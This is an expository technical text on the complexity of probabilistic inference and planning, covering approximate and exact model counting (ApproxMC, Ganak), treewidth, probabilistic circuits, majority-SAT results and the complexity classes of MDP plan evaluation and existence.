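Approximate counting becomes much easier for an algorithm that can call a SAT solver. Larry Stockmeyer introduced the idea in 1983: cut the set of solutions down at random until it is small, then estimate its original size from the number that remain and the fraction removed.

One way to do this is to add random parity constraints. For each constraint, a coin toss decides whether to include each variable, and one more toss decides whether the number of true variables among those included must be odd or even. Any given assignment satisfies a constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half the solutions. The outcomes for any two assignments are also independent, which keeps the number of surviving solutions close to its average. If the expected number of survivors is 100, the standard deviation is at most 10.

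In the running example, one possible constraint requires an even number of true values among x1 and x3. It keeps three of the five solutions, and doubling that count gives an estimate of 6. The odd version keeps the other two and gives an estimate of 4.

If each added random constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, a formula with 2^k solutions typically has none left after about k constraints. A SAT solver can detect when this happens, which gives the count to within a constant factor. To reduce the error, an algorithm can combine q copies of the formula, each with its own variables. The combined formula's count is the original count to the power q, so the algorithm estimates the combined count and takes the q-th root. With 140 copies, an estimate within a factor of 4 becomes one within about 1%.

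In 1986, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani built on Stockmeyer's work to show that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can approximate a count to any desired relative error, as Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi recount in *Approximate Model Counting*. So if P were equal to NP, approximate counting would be easy.

Some counting problems can be approximated without the oracle. A fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, or FPRAS, achieves relative error ε with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the size of the instance and 1/ε. (Any fixed probability above 1/2 would do, since taking the median of repeated runs increases it.) Karp and Luby found such a scheme in 1983 for formulas that join "and" terms with "or". The running example is equivalent to "x2, or (x1 and x3)", whose terms have 4 and 2 solutions. The algorithm picks one of these 6 pairs of a term and a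 solution at random, and scores it 0 if an earlier term covers the same assignment and 1 otherwise. The all-true assignment appears twice, so the average score is 5/6, and multiplying by 6 gives the number of solutions, 5. With t terms the average is at least 1/t, so sampling estimates it efficiently.

There is no FPRAS for counting the solutions of formulas that join "or" clauses with "and" unless NP = RP. Karp and Luby's method can be applied to the negation of such a formula to estimate how many assignments fail to satisfy it, but this helps little when solutions are rare. If only one assignment in a billion satisfies the formula, knowing the number of failures to within 1% gives almost no information about the number of solutions.

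### Counting and sampling are equivalent

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani also proved that approximate counting and almost uniform sampling of solutions reduce to each other. An agent that can count solutions can draw a random one by setting one variable at a time. In the running example, it sets x1 to true with probability 3/5, since three of the five solutions have x1 true. If x1 is true, it sets x2 to true with probability 2/3, since two of those three solutions have x2 true. It chooses x3 in the same way, so each solution is drawn with probability 1/5.

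Conversely, an agent that can sample solutions can estimate how many there are. It estimates the fraction with x1 true, fixes x1 to its more common value, samples again under that restriction, and repeats this for each remaining variable. Here the fractions for the chosen values are 3/5, 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is 1/5, the reciprocal of the count. Because every fraction is at least about 1/2, each takes few samples to estimate, even when solutions are a tiny share of all assignments.

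The equivalence depends on being able to sample again after fixing a variable. Forward sampling doesn't meet this requirement, because it can easily draw from the whole formula network but can't efficiently draw only from the states in which Y = 1.

### ApproxMC

ApproxMC is the best-known program for approximate counting by hashing, and its first version dates from 2013. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold based on ε. If the formula has fewer solutions than this, count them directly.
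2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until the number of surviving solutions falls below the threshold.
3. Count the survivors by calling a SAT solver repeatedly, each time excluding the solutions already found.
4. If there were i constraints, multiply the number of survivors by 2^i.
5. Repeat with new constraints and output the median of the estimates.

The output is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Later versions search efficiently for the right number of constraints, so the number of SAT calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. The guarantee covers accuracy and the number of calls, but a single call can still take exponential time.

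In practice the calls are often fast. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, by 2019 the best approximate counters could handle instances with half a million variables in under two hours on one high-end computing node, with estimates within a factor of 1.8 at 99% confidence. Yang and Meel (2025) report in *Rounding meets approximate model counting* that ApproxMC6 solved 204 more of 1,890 benchmark instances than ApproxMC and ran four times as fast.

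Applications that make thousands of queries need faster answers. In *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, Pote, Meel and Yang (2025) introduced ApproxMC7, which checks whether any solution survives instead of counting the survivors. On one instance, ApproxMC7 made 17 SAT calls, compared with 336 for ApproxMC. It solved 271 more of 2,247 instances than ApproxMC and ran twice as fast. However, *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) notes that ApproxMC7's correctness requires ε > 1, so it guarantees the count only to within a factor larger than 2.

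A random parity constraint includes about half the variables, and such long constraints can slow down a SAT solver. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) tested a way to shorten them. Where the method could drop a quarter of the variables, the median time per call fell by only about 10%.

### Relaxations that do not make counting easier

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, examined several weaker versions of counting that researchers had used on the assumption that they were easier. They proved that one of these, which allows an additive error in the number of solutions, is still #P-complete for errors up to 2^(n/2 − 2).

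The proof makes the count large enough for rounding to remove the error. The running example has three variables and 5 solutions. Adding a variable z and requiring the formula to hold only when z is true gives 5 + 8 = 13 solutions. Two copies of this new formula on separate variables together have 13² = 169 solutions over 8 variables. The permitted error is 4, so the estimate lies between 165 and 173, and its square root rounds to 13. Subtracting 8 recovers the exact count. The result is consistent with the success of forward sampling because the permitted error is a small fraction of all assignments, 4/256 here, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as n grows.

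Allowing mistakes doesn't make threshold questions easy either. If an algorithm could decide correctly with 90% probability whether a formula has at least c solutions, repeating it at each step of a binary search would give the exact count with high probability.

A gap around the threshold does help. For example, an algorithm might have to output yes when there are at least 1,024 solutions and no when there are at most 256, with either answer acceptable in between. It can add ten random parity constraints and call a SAT solver once to check whether any solution satisfies them all. The probability that one does is above 1/2 when there are at least 1,024 solutions and at most 1/4 when there are at most 256. Repeating this test distinguishes the two cases, and the number of repetitions needed depends only on the desired confidence. Such a test may be enough for an agent that wants to know whether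 a risk is above 1%, if it can accept either answer for risks between 0.25% and 1%.

### Markov chains and variational methods

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from the distribution given the evidence by making small random changes to a state. In its simplest form, the algorithm fixes the observed variables, gives the others arbitrary values, and repeatedly redraws them one at a time, each from its distribution given all the other variables. If the chain can reach every possible state, the fraction of time it spends in each converges to that state's conditional probability.

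This guarantee holds only in the limit, but an agent has to stop at some point. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that the basic method gives no advance bound on the number of trials, and that in tests this number grew without limit as the network's probabilities approached 0 and 1. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y copies it with one error in a million. Once both are true, each update has a one-in-a-million chance of changing either. An agent that ran the chain for 10,000 steps would almost certainly see X true every time and conclude that X has probability 1, when the correct value is 1/2. If Y copied X without error, the chain would never leave its starting state.

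Dagum and Chavez proved a finite bound for networks whose dependencies are weak in total. They multiply together a ratio from each node, similar to the one in the local variance bound. Their algorithm's running time is proportional to the fourth power of a bound on this product, so it is polynomial when the product is. Exact inference on such networks remains NP-hard, so approximation provably helps here if P ≠ NP. But the condition is demanding, since fifty nodes with a ratio of 2 each give a product of about 10^15.

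Variational methods replace summation with optimisation. They choose a family of simple distributions, often ones in which all variables are independent, and look for the member closest to the true distribution. For any distribution q over the unobserved variables x,

ln Pr(e) ≥ the average under q of ln(Pr(x, e) / q(x))

so a standard variational method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the evidence. In the running example with Y = 1, the best independent distribution sets x2 to true and makes x1 and x3 fair coins. It covers four of the five solutions and gives a lower bound of 1/2, compared with the true value of 5/8. It also makes x2 certain, when its true probability given the evidence is 4/5. Better optimisation can't fix this, because no independent distribution can cover all five solutions without also covering an assignment that violates the formula.

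Some variational methods give upper bounds too. *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* derives upper and lower bounds for two-layer networks in which each node depends monotonically on a weighted sum of its parents. The bounds rely on the influences of many parents averaging out. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a narrow gap between its bounds on every network, because such a method would be an approximation algorithm of the kind that Dagum and Luby ruled out.

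### Can approximation cure intractability?

Some cognitive scientists model human thought as Bayesian inference and answer worries about intractability by saying that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), object that approximation alone doesn't make such models tractable. In the most probable explanation problem, for example, it is NP-hard to find an explanation with close to the maximum probability, or one with conditional probability at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

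They accept that approximation algorithms often run fast and perform well. They argue that these algorithms succeed only on a restricted set of inputs, and that a modeller should identify the restriction and show that the real task satisfies it. In their view, the task is then tractable because of the restriction, not because the algorithm gives up exactness.

The best reply is that some cases require both restricting the network and approximating. On the weakly dependent networks that Dagum and Chavez studied, exact inference is NP-hard but approximation takes polynomial time, so the restriction alone is not enough. The choice of example also matters, because the 1997 algorithm estimates probabilities efficiently on networks where Abdelbar and colleagues showed that finding a good explanation remains hard. Kwisthout's own 2016 survey supports this reply, concluding that approximate and exact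 inference become tractable under notably different conditions.

Another reply, from Chakraborty and colleagues, is to count an algorithm as efficient if it makes polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. This is reasonable for software because SAT solvers perform well on many practical problems, but the algorithm's speed then depends on the formulas the solver receives. The reply doesn't refute the 2011 claim, because a system that relies on such calls still needs a reason to expect its own instances to be easy.

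## Problem structure that makes inference fast

The best-understood reason an inference problem is easy is that each small part of the model is connected to the rest through only a few variables. An algorithm can then sum out one part at a time, without listing every joint state.

### Variable elimination

Suppose a machine works on day 1. Each night a working machine breaks with probability 0.1, and engineers repair a broken one with probability 0.5. The network is a chain, X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, and an agent wants the probability that the machine works on day 4. Variable elimination moves each sum inwards, past the tables that don't mention its variable:

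Pr(x4) = Σ_x3 Pr(x4 | x3) Σ_x2 Pr(x3 | x2) Σ_x1 Pr(x2 | x1) Pr(x1)

The innermost sum removes X1 and leaves a two-entry table for day 2, with 0.9 for "working" and 0.1 for "broken". The next sum gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for "working" on day 3, and the last gives 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.844 for "working" on day 4. Each night requires four multiplications, so a year requires about 1,500, although the machine has 2^364 possible histories after day 1. If the agent has observed some of the days, it deletes the table entries that contradict its observations and rescales the result at the end.

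Counting works the same way. In the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), eliminating x1 leaves a table that records how many values of x1 satisfy the first clause, which is two if x2 is true and one if x2 is false. Eliminating x3 gives the same table for the second clause. Multiplying the tables and summing over x2 gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The order of elimination affects how large the tables get. Suppose x2 shared a clause with each of 50 other variables. Eliminating those 50 first would create only two-entry tables, but eliminating x2 first would create a table over all 50, with about 10^15 entries.

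### Treewidth

The treewidth, w, measures how well the best order can do. It is defined on an undirected graph of the network, with an edge between each variable and its parents and between any two parents of the same child. Eliminating a variable joins all its remaining neighbours to one another, because the new table includes all of them. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) uses an equivalent definition, in which a tree of overlapping groups covers the graph and w is one less than the size of the largest group.

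A chain has treewidth 1 and a k × k grid has treewidth k. If a variable has k parents, the treewidth is at least k, because that variable and its parents are all neighbours of one another.

With n variables that take d values each, variable elimination needs roughly n × d^(w+1) operations. For 1,000 yes/no variables, that is about 2 million operations at w = 10, which take a few milliseconds on a computer that does a billion operations a second. At w = 60, it is 2.3 × 10^21 operations, which take about 73,000 years. If the 1,000 variables have ten values each, even w = 10 requires 10^14 operations. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, but heuristics often find a good one.

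The same method finds the most probable explanation if it takes maximums instead of sums. It is less efficient on MAP, because it must sum out the irrelevant variables before it maximises over the others. This restricts the elimination order and can force the method to build tables over many variables, which is why MAP can be NP-complete even on polytrees of treewidth 2.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the cost?

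Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in 2010 that if the exponential time hypothesis is true, the time for exact inference must grow nearly exponentially with treewidth. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 1, solving SAT with n variables and three literals per clause takes at least about c^n steps in the worst case. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that solved the problem in 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis without refuting P ≠ NP.

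A simplified version of the argument uses the formula network. If the hypothesis is true, it also holds for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. The network built from such a formula has a number of nodes proportional to n, and its treewidth w can't exceed that number. An algorithm whose running time grew much more slowly than exponentially in w would therefore solve these formulas faster than the hypothesis allows.

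The result applies to algorithms that must accept any probability tables, so a particular network can have high treewidth and still be easy. For instance, if each table only records whether a group of variables contains an even number of true values, the problem is a system of linear equations, and Gaussian elimination counts the solutions in about n³ steps. A treewidth of 60 therefore rules out the standard method but doesn't show that a specific model is intractable.

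Kwisthout extends the 2010 result to approximate MAP. Under the same hypothesis, low treewidth is necessary for efficiently finding an explanation that has close to the highest probability, resembles the best one, or ranks among the top few. An algorithm that may sometimes return a wrong explanation can be efficient without low treewidth when the best explanation is very probable. If one explanation has probability 0.7, it will almost always make up more than half of 100 random samples that match the evidence, and such samples are quick to collect when the evidence isn't rare.

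Later work looked at memory as well as time. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, note that forward sampling has to store a variable's value only until it has drawn all the variable's children. Their parameter is the largest number of values the sampler must store at once, under the best order. This number is never smaller than the treewidth. For this parameter, deciding whether a probability is above zero is complete for the class XNLP, whose problems need little memory if the machine may guess, much as forward sampling does. Deciding whether Pr(h | e) exceeds a threshold q is complete for the corresponding majority class, XLPP.

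If a 2018 conjecture by Pilipczuk and Wrochna is right, any deterministic algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time at each fixed treewidth needs an amount of memory whose polynomial degree rises with the treewidth. Variable elimination uses memory in this way, because its largest tables can have about d^w entries.

Bodlaender and colleagues also show why inference can be slow even with few variables. Suppose each of k variables has as its value a random node from a graph with d nodes. For every pair of variables, a check is true if an edge joins their two nodes. All the checks can be true together only if the graph contains k nodes that are all neighbours of one another. Most theorists expect the time to find such a group to grow like d raised to a power that increases with k. A network of a few dozen variables can therefore be hard if some of them have thousands of possible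 values.

### Compiling a model into a circuit

An agent that asks many questions about one model can do the expensive part once. Knowledge compilation translates a formula into an equivalent circuit of "and" and "or" on which counting is easy. For the running example, one such circuit is

x2 or ((not x2) and x1 and x3)

It is decomposable, which means that the parts joined by an "and" share no variables, and deterministic, which means that no assignment makes two parts of an "or" true at once. These conditions let an algorithm compute the weighted count by replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. If each variable is true with probability 0.9, a single pass gives 0.981, the weighted count found earlier by splitting on x2. The same method would give 0.81 instead of 0.9 for "x1 and x1", which is not decomposable, and 1.8 for "x1 or x2", which is not deterministic.

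Probabilistic circuits use similar rules for models learned from data. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables. The uniform distribution over the running example's five solutions is a sum node with two children. The first child has weight 4/5, sets x2 to true, and makes x1 and x3 fair coin flips. The second has weight 1/5, sets x2 to false, and sets both x1 and x3 to true. To find the probability that x1 and x3 are both true, the algorithm replaces every factor for x2 with 1 and evaluates the circuit, which gives 4/5 × 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/5. The same method can sum out any other variable in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

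However, the circuit may have to be very large. Martens and Medabalimi proved that some distributions need exponentially large decomposable circuits even though other methods compute their sums efficiently. De Colnet and Mengel proved exponential gaps in size between several types of circuit. The proofs of these gaps don't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ PP.

Many circuits in use satisfy a stricter condition, structured decomposability, in which every product node divides its variables according to a fixed binary tree. Choosing this tree well can make a large difference. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026) summarises a talk by Stefan Szeider on colouring the squares of a grid. His method builds the tree from the meaning of the variables, such as their positions on the grid. It compiled 12 × 12 grids, while a standard tool's built-in search ran out of time at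 9 × 9.

### What circuits give up in expressive power

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, on next-token prediction. The circuits performed worse, which the paper attributes to two causes.

Circuits model text less accurately than Transformers partly because a circuit's prediction is a weighted average of a limited number of fixed distributions over the vocabulary. Natural text often has only one or two plausible next tokens, and averages represent such sharp predictions poorly. Transformers instead compute an unrestricted score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When Zhao and colleagues gave this kind of output to a hidden Markov model, a simple circuit, it performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer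 on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, it improved but still did worse than the Transformer. However, softmax is not a weighted average, so the altered model loses the one-pass sums that were the reason for using a circuit.

The other cause is the fixed tree. Zhao and colleagues built two artificial datasets and a circuit layout to match each. In one dataset tokens copy their neighbours, and in the other they copy distant tokens. The table gives the average loss per token (lower is better).

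| Data | Circuit for nearby copying | Circuit for distant copying | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby copying | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copying | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

With the right layout, a circuit nearly matches the Transformer. The wrong layout cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 23, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. The circuit's tree is fixed, whereas a Transformer can change which tokens it connects for each input.

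A sum node can join circuits that have different trees. The result is still decomposable, so sums can still be computed quickly. Zhao and colleagues prove that this larger family can compactly represent some functions that no single-tree circuit can represent compactly. Combining different trees reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431 on a mixture of the two copying tasks, but on the Penn Treebank the loss was 6.527 either way. The researchers conclude that nobody yet knows how to train such circuits well.

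It is less clear how much a fixed tree worsens performance on real language. On the Penn Treebank, Transformers restricted to fixed connections had losses of 3.827 and 3.871, against 3.818 for an unrestricted one. These differences are small, and most of the evidence for the second cause comes from artificial data. Other researchers already pair circuits with language models to steer what the models write.

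### How exact counters perform

Leading exact counters combine branching with the kind of decomposition that makes circuits efficient. They set one variable at a time, split what remains into parts that share no variables, count each part separately and multiply the counts. They store each part's count for reuse. When a partial assignment violates a clause, they work out the reason and add a clause that rules it out, so that they don't explore the same dead end twice. *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) lists D4, GPMC, Ganak and SharpSAT-TD as recent competition winners with this design. SharpSAT-TD also uses a tree of overlapping groups of variables, like the one that defines treewidth, to decide which variable to set next.

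Researchers have compared model counters at an annual contest since 2020, and the Model Counting Competition (2025) was the sixth. For the Model Counting Competition (2024), the organisers published half the formulas in advance and used the other half for the final evaluation, to try to prevent entrants from tuning their programs to the test.

Soos and Meel tested a new version of the model counter Ganak on 1,600 formulas from past competitions (*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, 2025). It finished 1,121 of them (70%) within an hour each, while the best earlier approach finished 1,032. These figures come from Ganak's developers, not from a competition. D4, an independent counter, had a similar success rate on a smaller set. Bryant and colleagues found that it finished 123 of 180 competition formulas within 4,000 seconds, according to *count-catcher* (2026).

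So leading programs compute exact counts for most of these formulas but fail on roughly three in ten. The percentages depend on how the organisers chose the formulas, so an agent's own problems could be much easier or harder.

Ganak is "probabilistic exact", meaning its answer is exact except for a small, bounded chance of error. It saves memory by storing short random fingerprints of the parts it has counted, and two different parts might occasionally get the same fingerprint. *GANAK* (Sharma et al., 2019) reports that the original version returned the correct count on every benchmark tested.

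Ordinary programming errors are a bigger worry. Marquis and colleagues describe bugs as still quite common in counters, so some tools now produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of D4's 123 answers. *count-catcher* turns certificates into theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of these theorems is that there are 14,200 ways to place 12 queens on a 12 × 12 board so that none attacks another.

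Exact counting can be faster than approximation. Marquis and colleagues write that exact methods often outperform approximate ones, such as the hashing used by ApproxMC. They recommend approximation for rough estimates on very large formulas and for projected counting, which counts the settings of a chosen subset of variables that can be extended to a full solution.

### The majority question with short clauses

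Akmal and Williams found a linear-time algorithm that decides whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses have at most three literals each. The formula needs neither low treewidth nor a small circuit. Linear-time algorithms also exist for any other fixed limit on clause length and for any fixed fraction in place of one half.

The idea is easiest to see with two literals per clause. Each clause rules out a quarter of all assignments, and clauses with no variables in common do so independently, so three of them leave at most (3/4)³, or 42%. The algorithm collects clauses that share no variables. If it finds three, the answer is no. Otherwise, it has at most two clauses, containing at most four variables, and every other clause contains at least one of those variables. Each of the at most 16 settings of these variables then leaves only clauses with a single literal,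 whose solutions are easy to count. In the running example, the algorithm collects only (x1 or x2). The four settings of x1 and x2 leave 2, 1, 2 and 0 solutions, for a total of 5 out of 8.

With three literals per clause, setting the shared variables leaves clauses with two literals, and counting the solutions of those is #P-complete. Akmal and Williams avoid this problem by looking for large groups of clauses that have only one literal in common, such as (a or b1 or c1) and (a or b2 or c2). If a is false, every remaining pair must contain a true literal, which happens in fewer than one in a million assignments when the group has 50 clauses. The algorithm can therefore replace the group with a and introduce only a tiny error. Their main technical step is to choose the groups so that if the simplified formula's fraction of satisfying assignments is below the threshold, the gap is larger than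 this error.

This doesn't make counting easy, because the fraction has to stay fixed as the formula grows. Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis had already proved that it is PP-complete to decide whether a formula with n variables and three literals per clause has at least 2^(n/2) solutions. With 100 variables, that threshold is one assignment in 2^50.

Small changes to the question can also make it hard again. Deciding whether *more than* half of all assignments satisfy the formula is NP-complete once clauses may have four literals. The hardness follows from an earlier construction, in which more than half of all assignments satisfy "y or F" exactly when F has a solution. If F has three literals per clause, adding y to each clause produces clauses with four. Adding a single clause of unlimited length to a formula with four-literal clauses makes even the "at least half" question PP-complete.

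E-MAJSAT asks whether an agent can make a formula true for most settings of the variables it doesn't control. It also becomes easier with three literals per clause, dropping from NP^PP-complete to NP-complete, so a SAT solver could in principle handle it.

The result helps much less when an agent conditions on evidence. Let G be any formula, and let K be the condition that a new variable x is true exactly when G is. A standard encoding writes K with three literals per clause by adding helper variables whose values are determined by the others, so the number of solutions stays the same. Given K, the probability that x is true is the fraction of assignments that satisfy G, so deciding whether it exceeds one half is as hard as MAJSAT. The agent needs to compare the solutions of K where x is true with those where x is false. The linear-time algorithm instead compares the solutions with all assignments,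 the vast majority of which give the helper variables inconsistent values.

### Random formulas

Deciding whether at least a fixed fraction of assignments satisfy a formula is easy for typical random formulas. Akmal and Williams point out that most of these formulas contain many clauses with no variables in common. Fewer than half of all assignments satisfy six such clauses with three literals each, so the algorithm can usually answer no after looking at a tiny part of the formula.

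Deciding whether a random three-literal formula is satisfiable is hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where such formulas change from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Exact counting becomes hard at much lower ratios. A formula with very few clauses breaks into small independent parts, and one with many clauses leads to early contradictions that cut the search short. In between, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables and there are many solutions. A formula with 100 variables and 150 random clauses, for example, has about 2.5 × 10^21 solutions on average.

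Birnbaum and Lozinskii reported in 1999 that their counter took longest at about 1.2 clauses per variable. A year later, Bayardo and Pehoushek added the step that splits a formula into independent parts, and the peak moved to about 1.5. Which ratio is hardest therefore depends partly on the program. Nobody has proved that exact counting is hard for typical random formulas at any ratio, even assuming P ≠ PP.

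## Planning when the state is visible

An agent that plans has to choose actions as well as calculate probabilities, and each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models this with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. It also has either a set of goal states or a numerical reward for each step. The agent always sees the current state. (If it saw only noisy signs of the state, the model would be a POMDP.)

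"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a model in which the last few states matter can be converted into a larger Markov model whose states each record the recent past (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999, *Decision-Theoretic Planning*).

Many agents maximise a discounted total of rewards, in which a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Results about reaching goals also cover this case. We scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and make the process stop with probability 1 − γ after each step. When it stops, it moves to a goal state with probability equal to the latest reward, and otherwise to a dead end. The plan most likely to reach the goal is the one with the highest discounted reward.

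### Flat and factored models

A flat model lists every state and gives a table of transition probabilities for each action. A factored model describes states by variables and gives a rule for how each action changes each variable.

The main example in Boutilier and colleagues is an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Its state combines one of five locations, one of five levels of tidiness and four yes/no facts, such as whether it is carrying coffee. This gives 400 possible states. With seven actions, a flat model has 1.12 million transition probabilities, and each further yes/no fact quadruples the number of probabilities. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives a more extreme example with ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. Ten short rules describe it completely, but the flat tables have 10 × 2^20 entries,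 or about 10.5 million.

Running time is measured against the length of the input, so whether an algorithm counts as fast depends on the format of the model. An algorithm that takes N² steps on N states runs in polynomial time on a flat model, but a factored model with n yes/no variables has 2^n states, so the same algorithm takes 4^n steps. Liberatore regards the lower complexity of flat planning as only apparent, because the flat format makes the input longer.

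Factored models can be written in many languages. A common one is a Bayesian network with one layer of variables for the present and another for the next step. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proved that several of these languages can be translated into one another with at most a polynomial increase in length, so the results below don't depend on which of them the agent uses.

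### Building a sand castle

Littman and colleagues illustrate planning with a domain that has two yes/no variables, "moat" and "castle". Both start false, and the goal is to make "castle" true. There are two actions:

- Digging creates a moat with probability 1/2 if there isn't one already.
- Building without a moat produces a castle with probability 1/4 and otherwise changes nothing. Building with a moat produces a castle with probability 1/2, changes nothing with probability 1/4 and destroys the moat with probability 1/4.

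Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding whether a given plan reaches the goal with probability above a threshold θ. Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". After two digs there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375

A conditional plan can use what the agent sees. Suppose the agent digs up to three times, stops digging once the moat exists, and then builds. The moat exists with probability 7/8 when it builds, so the plan succeeds with probability

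7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.46875

This plan digs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 times on average, so it uses fewer actions than "dig, dig, build" and also succeeds more often.

Plan existence is the problem of deciding whether any plan of a given kind and size succeeds with probability above θ. If θ is 1/2, "dig, dig, build" fails, but ignoring the moat and building three times passes, because it succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.578. An agent that can solve plan existence can also find such a plan by fixing one step at a time and checking whether a good enough plan still exists.

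Value iteration finds the best plan by working backwards from a deadline. Let V_k(s) be the highest achievable probability of success from state s with k actions left. It is 1 in a goal state. In other states V_0(s) is 0, and for larger k

V_k(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ_s' Pr(s' | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s')

With one action left, the agent should build, which succeeds with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there isn't. With two actions left and no moat, digging first gives a success probability of 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.375, while building first gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. With three left, digging first gives 0.5625 and building first gives 0.578. Continuing the calculation shows that digging remains worse however many actions are left, so the best plan in this domain is always to build.

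### How hard each kind of plan is

The table gives the results of Littman and colleagues and earlier results they cite. Each entry is the class for which the problem is complete. An unrestricted plan can be any rule for choosing actions, however long. A polynomial-depth plan can also be arbitrarily long to write down, but it stops after a polynomial number of actions. The other plans can have no more steps than the size of the domain's description.

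| Kind of plan | Flat: evaluate | Flat: find | Factored: evaluate | Factored: find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | – | P | – | EXP |
| Polynomial depth | – | P | – | PSPACE |
| Short, with loops | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Short, conditional, no loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Short fixed sequence | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Partial order, best case | NP | NP | NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Partial order, average | PP | NP | PP | NP^PP |
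| Partial order, worst case | co-NP | NP | co-NP^PP | NP^PP |

PL is the counterpart of PP for computations with very little memory, and every problem in it can be solved in polynomial time. A "co-" class swaps the yes and no answers of the original class, so co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that unrestricted flat planning is P-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time but adding processors probably can't speed it up dramatically. The deterministic versions of these problems can be solved very fast in parallel.

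In a factored model, even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) shows why with a domain that has a single action. Taking the action once moves the agent to a random assignment of a formula's variables, and taking it again moves the agent to the goal if the assignment satisfies the formula. For the running example, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), this plan succeeds with probability 5/8. Deciding whether the plan succeeds more than half the time is therefore MAJSAT. The problem is in PP because a computation with random coin tosses can simulate the plan.

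Polynomial-depth planning is harder because the agent's choices can alternate with chance many times, and each choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose chance sets x1 and the agent must then set x2 to the opposite value. An agent that sees x1 always succeeds, while a fixed sequence succeeds half the time. With many such turns, success is certain only if for every move by chance there is a good reply, and so on, which is how PSPACE-complete problems arise. The problem stays in PSPACE because an algorithm can go through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time and reuse its memory. (Practical tree search explores only part of this tree.)

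Loops make plans hard to evaluate even when actions have no random effects and the agent has no choices to make. A domain with 100 yes/no variables can represent a binary counter, so a plan that repeats one action may run for 2^100 steps before it reaches the goal. More generally, the variables can store a computer's memory and the action can carry out one step of its program, so evaluating the plan means finding out what the program will do.

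A partially ordered plan leaves the order of some steps open. For example, one plan for the sand-castle domain has three digs and two builds, with at least two digs before each build. The agent can do both builds after the third dig, which succeeds with probability 0.65625, or do the third dig between the two builds, which succeeds with probability 0.671875. Such a plan can have exponentially many orderings even in a domain with few states, so evaluating its average success is PP-complete in flat models as well as factored ones.

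### The only unconditional entry

Unrestricted factored planning is the only problem in the table whose hardness doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Littman proved that it is EXP-complete, and P is known to be smaller than EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) make the same distinction about worst-case hardness in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*. They call problems complete for NP, NP^PP or PSPACE "probably intractable" and reserve "provably intractable" for problems whose hardness has been proved without such an assumption.

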